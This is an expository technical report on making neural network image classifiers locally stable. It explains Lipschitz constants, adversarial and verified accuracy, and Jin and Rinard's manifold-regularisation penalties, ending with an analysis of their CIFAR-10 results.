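# Making neural networks locally stable with manifold regularisation: controlling the stability constant and the cost in accuracy

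## What local stability means and how it differs from accuracy

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable parameters that takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions agree with the known labels of a set of examples. Ordinary training does not limit how sharply the scores change between an example and a point very near it, and in practice they can change very sharply. One way to reduce these changes is to add a term that penalises them to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Manifold regularisation provides such terms. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where many examples have no label. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) adapts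 it to make networks locally stable, meaning that a small change to the input should change the output only slightly, or leave the label unchanged. Stability differs from accuracy because a network can assign the same wrong label to an example and to the points near it.

The best-known failure of local stability comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (as reported in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). They moved each value up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, so every shift increased the loss.

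Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a score that is a weighted sum of n input values, where the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so with m = 0.1 and a shift of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), the score can rise by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

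### Radius, norm and stability constant

Specifying how small a change is requires a radius ε and a norm, which is a way of measuring length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8/255. The same radius allows different changes under different norms. With 3,072 input values, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from its centre. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks built to withstand small perturbations, uses a radius of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on the same images.

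Jin and Rinard define two forms of stability. A real-valued function f is ε-δ stable at an input x if |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ within distance ε of x. A classifier is ε-stable at x if it gives x and every such x′ the same label. Neither definition refers to the correct label.

Terminology varies between papers. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier "robust" when its label is constant within the radius and "astute" when that constant label is also correct. Jin and Rinard call the first kind of classifier "stable" and the second "robust", and this report uses their terms from here on.

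The stability constant, also called the local Lipschitz constant, puts a number on the first definition. At an input x with radius ε it is

L = the largest value of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ ≠ x within distance ε of x.

The change in output therefore satisfies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the output at any x′ within the radius differs from f(x) by at most 0.5, so f is ε-δ stable with δ = 0.5.

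A small stability constant is a stricter requirement than a small output change over the whole radius, because a function can meet the second without meeting the first. For example, a function of one variable could equal 0 up to x = 0.001, climb to 0.5 at x = 0.002 and stay there. Its output never differs from its value at x = 0 by more than 0.5, but its stability constant at x = 0 is 0.5/0.002 = 250.

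### The Jacobian

For a smooth function, the stability constant comes from the derivatives. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For example, the map f₁ = 3x₁, f₂ = 4x₁ + 5x₂ has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

Two norms of this matrix matter for training penalties. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector in ℓ2 length, here √45 ≈ 6.71, so it is the exact stability constant of this linear map in ℓ2. The input step (1, 1) is stretched by that factor, since it has length √2 and changes the output by (3, 9), which has length √90. Along (1, −1) the stretch is only √5 ≈ 2.24. The Frobenius norm is never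 smaller than the spectral norm, so it is a safe upper bound, and it is easier to compute. Neither norm is the right constant for ℓ∞ perturbations. When ℓ∞ measures both input and output, the constant is 9, because raising both inputs by ε raises the second output by 9ε.

A neural network is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies from point to point. In the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) therefore express the Lipschitz constant over a region as the largest factor by which the Jacobian at any point there can stretch a vector. Jin and Rinard use the same idea to show that f is ε-δ stable at x if the gradient norm is at most δ/ε everywhere within ε of x.

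"Everywhere" matters because a network's slope can jump between nearby points. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the networks piecewise linear, and the slope can change abruptly where two pieces meet. For example, the function max(0, 100(x − 0.01)) has slope 0 at x = 0, but its value reaches 2 at x = 0.03. If x = 0 is the training point, a penalty on the Jacobian at that point alone would be zero despite this rise.

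### From stable scores to stable labels

The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, connects the constant to the label. It is negative when the network is wrong. If no score changes by more than Lε within radius ε, the correct score can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε, so a margin above 2Lε keeps the label correct throughout that radius. Yang and colleagues prove the case with a gap of 2, a constant of 1/r and a radius of r. With a margin of 3 and L = 20, the bound guarantees the correct label for any radius below 3/40 = 0.075.

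L alone therefore does not determine whether a label is stable. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L and the margin by ten, but changes no label. A comparison of two networks' values of L has to account for the scale of their scores.

### Robust means stable and correct

A classifier is ε-robust at an input if it gives the correct label to every point within ε of it. This holds exactly when the classifier is ε-stable at the input and correct there. If every point in the neighbourhood gets the correct label, then so does the input itself, and all the labels agree. Conversely, if all the labels agree with the input's label and that label is correct, then every point gets the correct label.

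Jin and Rinard state a similar equivalence for real-valued functions: f is ε-δ robust at x if and only if it is ε-δ stable there and f(x) equals the target y. Here "robust" means that every output within the radius is less than δ from y. Stability and f(x) = y together imply robustness, because if the output starts at y and moves by less than δ, it stays within δ of y. The only exception is the borderline case where the output changes by exactly δ. But robustness does not imply f(x) = y. If y = 1, δ = 0.2 and f is 1.1 everywhere, f is robust because every output is 0.1 from the target, yet f(x) ≠ y. Robustness does not imply stability with the same δ either, since outputs of 0.85 and 1.15 are both within 0.2 of the target but differ by 0.3. The error does not affect their experiments, which use classifiers, for which the equivalence is exact.

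Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, carry the same split over to a whole population of inputs:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently.

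A network can be stable without being accurate. One that returns the same scores for every input has L = 0 and is stable at every input for every radius, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a constant classifier has lower robust error than a perfectly accurate one. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between consecutive stretches of length ε. The classifier that always gives the true label has natural error 0, but every input lies within ε of a label change, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. The classifier that always answers "positive" has natural error 1/2, boundary error 0 and robust error 1/2. The example is artificial, and researchers dispute whether real data force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

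### Clean, robust and verified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the network also gives the correct label to every point within ε of the input. It is much harder to measure, because there are too many such points to test. Researchers instead bound it from above with attacks and from below with proofs.

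An attack searches for a perturbation that produces a wrong label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in the neighbourhood and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the radius whenever it falls outside. Jin and Rinard's test ran 20 PGD steps of size 2/255 from each of 10 random starts. Reported robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both with and without the attack. A successful attack proves that the input is not robust, but a failed one may have missed a harmful perturbation, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

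How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Jin and Rinard's comparison table includes an earlier network trained with only the one-step method from the panda example. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, its clean accuracy is 90.3% and its robust accuracy under PGD is 0.0%.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack to make robustness evaluations depend less on how a tester tunes an attack. It combines two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly while at least one other worked well. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's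 popularity as a benchmark to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Among the 98 RobustBench networks that Bunzel tabulated for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, mean accuracy is 87.49% on clean inputs and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust network reaches 93.6% on clean inputs and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

Verified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts only the inputs for which a verifier has proved that no point within the radius gets a wrong label. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It typically computes bounds on the scores over the whole neighbourhood at once and, where the bounds are too loose to decide, splits the problem into smaller cases. In the yearly competition for such tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition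 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a typical problem consists of a network, one input image, a radius ε and a time limit. The tool may prove the property, produce a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer. Verified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a verifier with loose bounds undercounts robust inputs. Even a proof may not fully cover the network as it runs, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network uses rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the result in cases very close to a class boundary.

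Two networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) illustrate how the three accuracies relate. Both have the same architecture and use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first was trained on PGD examples. The second was trained on PGD examples and a bound on the worst-case loss, which makes proofs easier.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Verified |
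|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Trained with a worst-case bound as well | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The second network's true robust accuracy must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%. The measurements hardly narrow down the first network's robust accuracy. The verifier settled none of its first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each, which reflects how hard the proofs are and isn't evidence that the network is fragile.

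Zhang and colleagues' split shows how many correct answers each network loses to perturbation, which the accuracies alone do not. The first network has a natural error of 11.33% and a boundary error of at least 16.26%. The second has a natural error of 20.79% and a boundary error between 10.82% and 14.13%. The second network therefore loses fewer correct answers to perturbation, but it also has fewer to begin with.

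### The training objective

If robustness is stability plus correctness, a training loss can have one term for each:

minimise the average over training examples of V(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + γ · S(f, xᵢ).

V is the fitting loss, which is small when the output agrees with the label yᵢ. S is the stability term, which measures how much the output changes near xᵢ and need not use the label, and γ is the penalty weight. Jin and Rinard's working hypothesis is that pursuing the two aims separately, fitting the labels and keeping the output stable, will produce robustness as a by-product. Their loss has more than one weighted penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' version, S measures the largest disagreement between the output at xᵢ and the output at any point within ε of it. Adversarial training, the main alternative, computes the fitting loss at attacked inputs and has no separate stability term in its standard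 form.

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training. A very large γ favours functions with zero penalty, such as a constant function. A function that is flat around each training point and changes only between these flat regions also has zero penalty, and it can fit every label as long as the neighbourhoods of differently labelled points do not overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that deep networks can represent such functions but shallow linear models cannot. Training may still fail to find one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a weighted stability loss to a classification loss. Training probably settles at a compromise between the two opposing losses, since a network whose outputs had all collapsed together would classify badly.

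## From smoothness on a data manifold to a penalty on nearby inputs

Manifold regularisation began as a way to learn from unlabelled examples. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, start with two labelled points, one positive and one negative. From these alone, the natural boundary between the classes is a straight line. If many unlabelled points then show that the data are arranged in a circular pattern, a circular boundary becomes more natural.

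This inference assumes that two inputs close together along the data manifold tend to have the same label. Distance along the manifold can differ greatly from straight-line distance. In the standard "two moons" test set, the points form two interlocking crescents, and the tip of one crescent can lie closer to the other crescent than to the far end of its own. Belkin and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled points would be of little use if labels had no relation to the arrangement of the inputs.

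### One penalty for the whole space and one for the manifold

Their training objective adds two penalties to the fitting loss V:

minimise the average over labelled examples of V(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + γ₁ · A(f) + γ₂ · I(f).

A(f) is the ambient penalty, which measures how complex f is over the whole input space. For a linear function f(x) = w · x, it can simply be the sum of the squared weights. I(f) is the intrinsic penalty, which measures how much f varies along the manifold M. One natural choice is the average squared slope along M:

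I(f) = ∫ ‖∇ₘf(x)‖² dP(x), taken over M.

Here P is the distribution of inputs on the manifold, so slopes count for more where inputs are common. The manifold gradient ∇ₘf is the part of the ordinary gradient that points along the surface. For example, if M is the horizontal axis in a plane with coordinates (h, v), the function f = h + 100v has ordinary gradient (1, 100), but its gradient along M is just 1. The intrinsic penalty therefore ignores the steep vertical slope. Belkin and colleagues regard this as correct, because smoothness perpendicular to the manifold does not matter for classifying points on it. However, local stability depends heavily on smoothness in those directions, since a perturbation can push an input off the manifold.

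They give two reasons for keeping the ambient penalty as well. A finite sample of points does not determine the function between them, so minimising the intrinsic penalty alone is an ill-posed problem. The data also may not lie near a manifold, in which case smoothness over the whole space may be the better guide.

### The graph Laplacian

The integral cannot be computed directly because M is unknown. Belkin and colleagues replace it with a sum over all N training points, labelled and unlabelled:

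I(f) ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))².

The points form a graph, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between points i and j. A common choice is wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s), which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. The number s sets the kernel's width, which is how far apart two points can be and still count as neighbours. The sum doesn't use labels, so an unlabelled point contributes as much as a labelled one.

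The sum approximates the integral, up to a scale factor, because the difference in output between two very close points is roughly the slope between them times their distance. The weights suppress distant pairs, where this estimate would be poor. If the sample is dense, the step from a point to its near neighbours runs almost along the manifold, so the sum measures the slope only along the manifold.

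The same sum has a compact matrix form. Let W be the matrix of weights, D the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of W, and f the list of outputs at the N points. The matrix D − W is the graph Laplacian. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives the identity

fᵀ(D − W)f = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))².

The factor of ½ makes no practical difference, since the penalty weight γ₂ can absorb it.

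The weights strongly favour close neighbours, as an example with three points shows. Let a and b be 0.1 apart, let c be 5 away from both, and set s = 1. The weight between a and b is exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99, and the weight between c and either of the others is exp(−25) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Suppose the outputs are 0 at a, 1 at b and 100 at c. Counting each pair once, the pair a and b contributes 0.99 to the sum. The two pairs that include c together contribute about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, even though the output at c differs from the others by about 100, so c is effectively absent from the graph.

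A wider kernel would make c contribute to the sum again. With s = 25, the weight of c rises to exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. But a difference in output across a distance of 5 is a poor measure of the slope at either end, so the sum would no longer estimate the integral.

When the points are dense enough, the graph can extend a label's influence to distant points. The fitting loss holds the output near the label at a labelled point, and each edge adds a penalty when the outputs at its two points differ. Belkin and colleagues show this on 200 points from the two-moons set, with one labelled point per crescent. They use a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the labelled points of both classes. With γ₂ = 0, the two labelled points alone determine the boundary. As they raise γ₂ to 0.01 and then to 1, the boundary bends to follow the crescents.

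### Two obstacles to using the graph for stability

Jin and Rinard identify two reasons why this penalty, used as it stands, would not make a neural network locally stable.

One problem is that training images are too sparse. The graph sum approaches the integral only when the samples densely cover the manifold. For CIFAR-10, Jin and Rinard generously assume that each image accounts for everything within 0.25 of it, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Covering the input space then takes at least two images along each of its 3,072 dimensions, or at least 2³⁰⁷² images in total. The 50,000 training images could not cover even 16 dimensions, which would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

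The first figure overstates the problem, because the manifold assumption is that images do not fill the input space. The second is more relevant. If the image manifold has 16 or more dimensions, the training set is too small to cover it even at this coarse scale, and most points in the graph are in the same position as c. Jin and Rinard conclude that the original penalty yields almost no information here. A much larger set of unlabelled images would help, and they point out that the four most robust networks in Croce and Hein's evaluation were all trained with additional data.

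The other obstacle is that the integral is an average, whereas stability depends on the worst change near each point, so a function with a tiny average slope can still be unstable in places. For example, a function in three dimensions might be 0 everywhere except for a cone-shaped spike of radius r that rises to 1 at a training point. The squared slope inside the spike is 1/r², and the spike occupies a volume of about 4.2r³, so with inputs spread evenly at density 1 it adds about 4.2r to the integral. With r = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.04 and the stability constant at the training point is 100. Making the spike narrower lowers the penalty and raises the constant.

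Such spikes are also a problem for the method's original purpose. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou find that, for inputs in several dimensions, the solution degenerates into an uninformative function as the number of unlabelled points grows and the number of labelled points stays fixed. The function can fit each label with a narrow spike and stay almost constant elsewhere, with almost no penalty.

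Jin and Rinard accept that average smoothness and stability are different properties, but give two reasons to expect smoothness to help with stability. They argue that a perfectly smooth function is constant on the manifold and therefore stable, and that the two properties converge as the radius ε approaches zero. Neither reason is strong for a fixed radius. For example, if the manifold is the horizontal axis and v is the vertical coordinate, the function 100v is constant on the manifold, but moving an input up by 0.03 changes the output by 3.

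### Replacing neighbours with perturbed copies

They create the missing neighbours by adding several random perturbations, each shorter than ε, separately to each training point xᵢ. The resulting copies lie in a thin layer around the manifold, which includes the off-manifold inputs where the network needs to be stable. The copies need no labels, and one can draw any number of them.

Jin and Rinard then argue that building the graph from copies does not change what it measures. Their proposition concerns n points drawn uniformly from the manifold and a fixed number of copies of each. It states that if ε² < s, the Laplacian of the original points and the Laplacian of the copies converge to the same operator as n grows. The two graphs would then penalise functions in the same way in the limit. The condition says that the perturbations must be shorter than √s, the distance over which the kernel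 weights fall off. The proof sketch has two steps:

1. With one copy per point, the perturbation changes each kernel weight by an amount of order ε/√s, which is small when ε is well below √s.
2. With several copies per point, the resampled Laplacian is an average over several perturbed versions of the manifold, and each of these has the same limit.

The proposition is too strong as stated, for fixed ε and s, because an error of order ε/√s does not shrink as n grows. For example, the graph penalty of the function 100v is exactly zero for every n on original points along the horizontal axis, but on copies scattered above and below the axis it stays positive however many copies there are. The limits can agree only if ε shrinks to zero faster than √s. The paper's appendix partly addresses this by noting that recovering the gradient integral requires s to approach zero. This forces ε to zero too,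 so in the limit the copies are samples from the original manifold.

This discrepancy helps in training stable networks. Because ε is not zero, the copies reveal the steep vertical slope that the original graph missed. The proposition therefore explains where the penalty comes from better than it predicts how it behaves in training, where n is 50,000 and ε rises to 8/255 instead of shrinking towards zero.

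### Dropping the long edges

In the graph of copies, edges between copies of the same image are short, and edges between copies of different images are usually much longer. Jin and Rinard keep the short edges and drop the long ones, arguing that the long ones have negligible weight.

A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 supports dropping the edges between different images. Suppose each image has two copies at opposite corners of its ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Each corner is 1.74 from the centre in ℓ2 distance, so applying the condition ε² < s to that distance requires s to be above about 3.02. With s = 4, the two copies are about 3.5 apart and the edge between them has weight 0.05. Pixel values in this set have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two randomly chosen images are about 20 apart and the edge between them has a weight of around 10⁻⁴². The roughly 5 billion long edges outnumber the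 50,000 short ones by 100,000 to 1, which is far too little to offset the difference in weight. Some pairs of images are much closer than average, and dropping their edges loses more.

Jin and Rinard also cite a result from graph theory that sampling edges with probability proportional to their weight gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum. Their method discards every long edge instead of sampling, so the result does not strictly apply. The approximation depends on the long edges contributing negligibly to the sum, and Jin and Rinard do not expect it to improve on the original penalty when data are dense.

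What remains is a separate sum for each training point, over pairs of its own copies. In training, Jin and Rinard use one pair per point. They choose a random perturbation ρᵢ whose every entry is either +ε or −ε, and compare the outputs at xᵢ + ρᵢ and xᵢ − ρᵢ. All such pairs are the same distance apart, so they all have the same kernel weight, and the penalty weight can absorb it. The penalty becomes

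S = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ + ρᵢ) − f(xᵢ − ρᵢ)‖².

Each pair also gives a lower bound on the stability constant. The two copies are 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, so if their outputs differ by 0.5 with ε = 8/255, the stretch ratio is 0.5/0.063 ≈ 8. The stability constant at xᵢ is at least this large, because the output must change by at least 0.25 between xᵢ and one of the copies. The pair gives no upper bound. If f rises equally on both sides of a point, as 100|x| does around x = 0, the two outputs are equal and the penalty is zero, but the stability constant is 100.

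### What is left of the manifold

The final penalty has lost most of its connection to the manifold. The original graph measured slope only in directions in which the data vary, but the new penalty measures it equally in every direction around each training point.

If the network is linear between the two copies, their outputs differ by 2Jρ, where J is the Jacobian. Averaged over all choices of sign in ρ, the squared length of this difference is 4ε² times the squared Frobenius norm of J. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) from the previous section, the sign choices (1, 1) and (1, −1) give squared lengths of 4ε² × 90 and 4ε² × 10. The average is 4ε² × 50, where 50 is the squared Frobenius norm. This norm sums the squared slopes along all input directions with equal weight, whether or not real images vary in those directions.

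The penalty also no longer compares different data points. An unlabelled image can still be perturbed to make the network more stable around it. But no edge connects it to any other image, so the penalty does not push the network to give it the same label as a similar labelled one. Labels therefore no longer spread between points as they did along the two crescents. The manifold now matters only through the positions of the training points, which determine where the penalty applies. The same formula could be derived without mentioning a manifold, by requiring similar outputs at randomly perturbed copies of each input.

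### When the penalty only shrinks the weights

Manifold regularisation can fail to use the arrangement of the data even when its graph is intact. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Max-Margin Graph Cuts* (Kveton, Valko and colleagues, 2010) gives an example, which Valko explains further, with the linear classifier f = α₁h + α₂v. The data form two square clusters with one labelled point in each, and every edge of the graph is either horizontal or vertical.

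Along a horizontal edge only h changes, so the squared difference in output is α₁² times the squared length of the edge. Along a vertical edge it is α₂² times the squared length. Adding up all the edges with their weights gives

fᵀ(D − W)f = (Δ/2)(α₁² + α₂²), with Δ = 218.351.

The manifold penalty here is the ordinary penalty on squared weights, multiplied by a constant. If the ambient penalty has weight 0.1, adding the manifold penalty with weight 0.1 has the same effect as raising the ambient weight to about 11. With only two labelled points, that change makes the scores vary less steeply but leaves the boundary where it would be without any unlabelled points, and that boundary fails to separate the clusters.

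The linear function fails because its family of functions is too restricted. It has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat inside the clusters and steep between them. Kveton and colleagues found that cubic functions also failed on this problem, while a more flexible family, built from a Gaussian kernel, separated the clusters. Their results on real data were similar but less uniform. When they labelled 1% of the training examples in a letter-recognition task, adding the manifold penalty raised the error of a linear SVM from 18.90% to 30.94% but lowered the error of a Gaussian-kernel SVM from 20.06% to 17.61%. In an image-segmentation task with the same share of labels, the penalty helped even the linear classifier.

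For a linear classifier, the penalty on perturbed copies always has this weakness, because the Jacobian is the same at every input. On average, the penalty equals 4ε² times the sum of the squared weights, wherever the training points are. A neural network need not have this weakness, because its Jacobian can vary between inputs.

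## A network trained with the manifold penalty: method and results

The penalty on pairs of perturbed copies misses functions such as 100|x|, which are steep but rise equally on both sides of the training point. Jin and Rinard therefore add a second penalty for changes from one linear piece of the network to another between the two copies in each pair.

### Activation patterns

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to get z. The unit is on and outputs z if z is positive, and is off and outputs zero otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of these on and off states across all hidden units. Among inputs with the same pattern, each unit either always outputs z or always outputs zero, so the whole network acts as one linear function plus a constant.

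The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. In the first layer, z is linear in the input, so each unit's state restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). With the first-layer states fixed, z in the second layer is also linear in the input, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it is convex.

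If x + ρ and x − ρ have the same activation pattern, the network is linear along the whole line between them, and the change from x to either copy is exactly half the difference between the copies. Penalising changes of state therefore deals with the 100|x| problem. A network can build that function as 100·ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(−x), with one unit on to the right of zero and the other on to the left. Both units change state between the copies, so the penalty is positive even though the outputs are equal.

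The number of units whose states differ is the Hamming distance between the two patterns. Gradient-based training cannot reduce this number directly, because it is a whole number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jin and Rinard replace each unit's state with tanh(αz), a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1, and set α = 8. If z is 0.5 at one copy and −0.5 at the other, the two values differ by almost 2. If z is 0.5 and 1, they differ by less than 0.001. If z is 0.01 and −0.01, the unit still changes state, but the values differ by only about 0.16.

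### One training step

For each training example x with label y, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation ρ whose every entry is +ε or −ε. The points x + ρ and x − ρ are then opposite corners of the box of inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of x.
2. Run the network on x, x + ρ and x − ρ.
3. Compute the fitting loss at x.
4. Compute the squared length of the difference between the outputs at the two corners.
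5. For every hidden unit, compare tanh(αz) at the two corners, and add up the sizes of the differences.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5 by their penalty weights, add them to the fitting loss, and adjust the parameters to lower the total.

With a and b as the two penalty weights, the loss for one example is

V(f(x), y) + a · ‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖² + b · Σⱼ |tanh(αzⱼ(x + ρ)) − tanh(αzⱼ(x − ρ))|.

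Adversarial training with PGD searches for a harmful perturbation in several sequential steps per batch. This method involves no such search, and its two extra passes can run in parallel. Jin and Rinard report a training time of 3 GPU hours and cite 80 for adversarial training. The 80-hour figure comes from earlier work, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the time saved.

### How much of the neighbourhood the corners control

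Jin and Rinard argue that sampling corners controls the whole neighbourhood. They would be right if every corner of the box had the same activation pattern. The region with that pattern is convex, so it would contain the entire box. The network would then be linear on the box, and a linear function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at corners.

However, each training step compares only two of the 2³⁰⁷² corners, and equal patterns at those two guarantee linearity only along the line between them. Later epochs draw new corners, which adds more lines through x, but training only ever samples a tiny fraction of the corners.

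A random corner is also a mild test, for the same reason that random noise does less harm than the perturbation in the panda example. Suppose the network is linear over the box and one of its scores has gradient g. The score typically changes by ε times the ℓ2 length of g at a random corner, and by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g at the worst one. The worst change is at most √3,072 ≈ 55 times the typical one, a ratio reached when all 3,072 entries of g are equal in size. For a linear function, a low average penalty therefore limits the worst case, but only loosely.

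The Hamming penalty has the same weakness. A first-layer unit changes state between the copies only if ρ shifts its z past zero. For a unit that reads a 3 by 3 patch in three colours (27 values) with weights of equal size, the largest possible shift is about 5 times the typical one, and only 2 of the 134 million sign choices produce it. The unit can therefore keep its state in nearly every draw and still change it under attack.

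In deeper layers, z is not linear in the input, so it may reach its extremes inside the box. For example, a second-layer unit that computes ReLU(0.01 − |x|) is off at both x = −0.03 and x = 0.03 but on at x = 0, so comparing its states at the two ends would not detect the change. The Hamming penalty still counts the two first-layer units that build |x|, since both change state. But linearity is guaranteed only if every unit in every layer has matching states, and training only makes mismatches rarer.

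Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), calculate how far the linear region around an input extends instead of sampling it. They want stable derivatives because people use them to explain a network's predictions, and these explanations are unreliable if the derivatives change abruptly between nearby inputs. Within the region containing x, each unit's z is linear in the input, so the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary where z reaches zero is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. The smallest of these distances is the radius of a ball around x in which no unit changes state. For example, if one unit has z = 0.3 and a gradient of length 1, and another has z = −0.1 and a gradient of length 2, the distances are 0.3 and 0.05, so the radius is 0.05.

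Within that ball the Jacobian is constant, and its spectral norm is the exact ℓ2 stability constant, which cannot be established by sampling any number of pairs. But the radius is hard to train on because it depends only on the unit closest to switching. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting objective as rigid and non-smooth, and train on a relaxed version. The ball would also have to be large to cover the perturbations that Jin and Rinard consider, since the corners of the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from its centre. Even a large linear region does not ensure local stability, because the linear function inside it can be steep.

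### Settings

Jin and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network is a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that carry values past groups of layers. During training, they raise ε from 2/255 to 8/255. The output penalty's weight starts at 0.8 and the Hamming penalty's at 2,400. Both weights rise linearly to ten times their starting values between epochs 20 and 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

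For a fixed Jacobian, the output penalty grows with ε², so the fourfold rise in ε multiplies it by 16. The tenfold rise in its weight brings the total increase to a factor of 160. The network can therefore fit the labels while the penalties are weak, before it has to become stable. Jin and Rinard report results with either penalty removed, but they do not vary the weights systematically.

They also trained a much smaller network for verification, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 128 units. For this network, the output weight starts at 0.4 and the Hamming weight at 9,000, which is 22,500 times the output weight, compared with 3,000 times in the large network. The greater emphasis on activation patterns makes sense because their verifier uses mixed-integer programming, which needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be either on or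 off within the box. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations, so each unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box makes the proof easier.

### Results on CIFAR-10

These are the 2020 results for the large network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, next to the figures that Jin and Rinard quote for adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 69.95% | 40.54% |
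| Output penalty only | 34.74% | 20.11% |
| Hamming penalty only | 90.24% | 24.87% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Jin and Rinard also tested the network trained with both penalties against AutoAttack+, a version of AutoAttack that takes slightly more computation. The network's robust accuracy fell to 36.90%.

The network trained with both penalties is much more robust than an ordinarily trained one, which has almost no robust accuracy at this radius. It is less accurate than an adversarially trained network, by about 17 points on clean inputs and 5 points under PGD.

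Most of the shortfall comes from inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Of the inputs it classifies correctly, 58% keep the correct label under PGD, compared with 52% for adversarial training. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's relative stability, because a less accurate network may be right mainly on easy images, which are probably also harder to attack.

The ablations show that the two penalties have different effects. With the Hamming penalty alone, the network is very accurate, but only 28% of its correct answers remain correct under attack. This is consistent with the fact that a linear region can be steep, since nothing in that loss directly limits the slope. With the output penalty alone, 58% of the correct answers remain correct, the same share as with both penalties, but the network's accuracy is low even without an attack.

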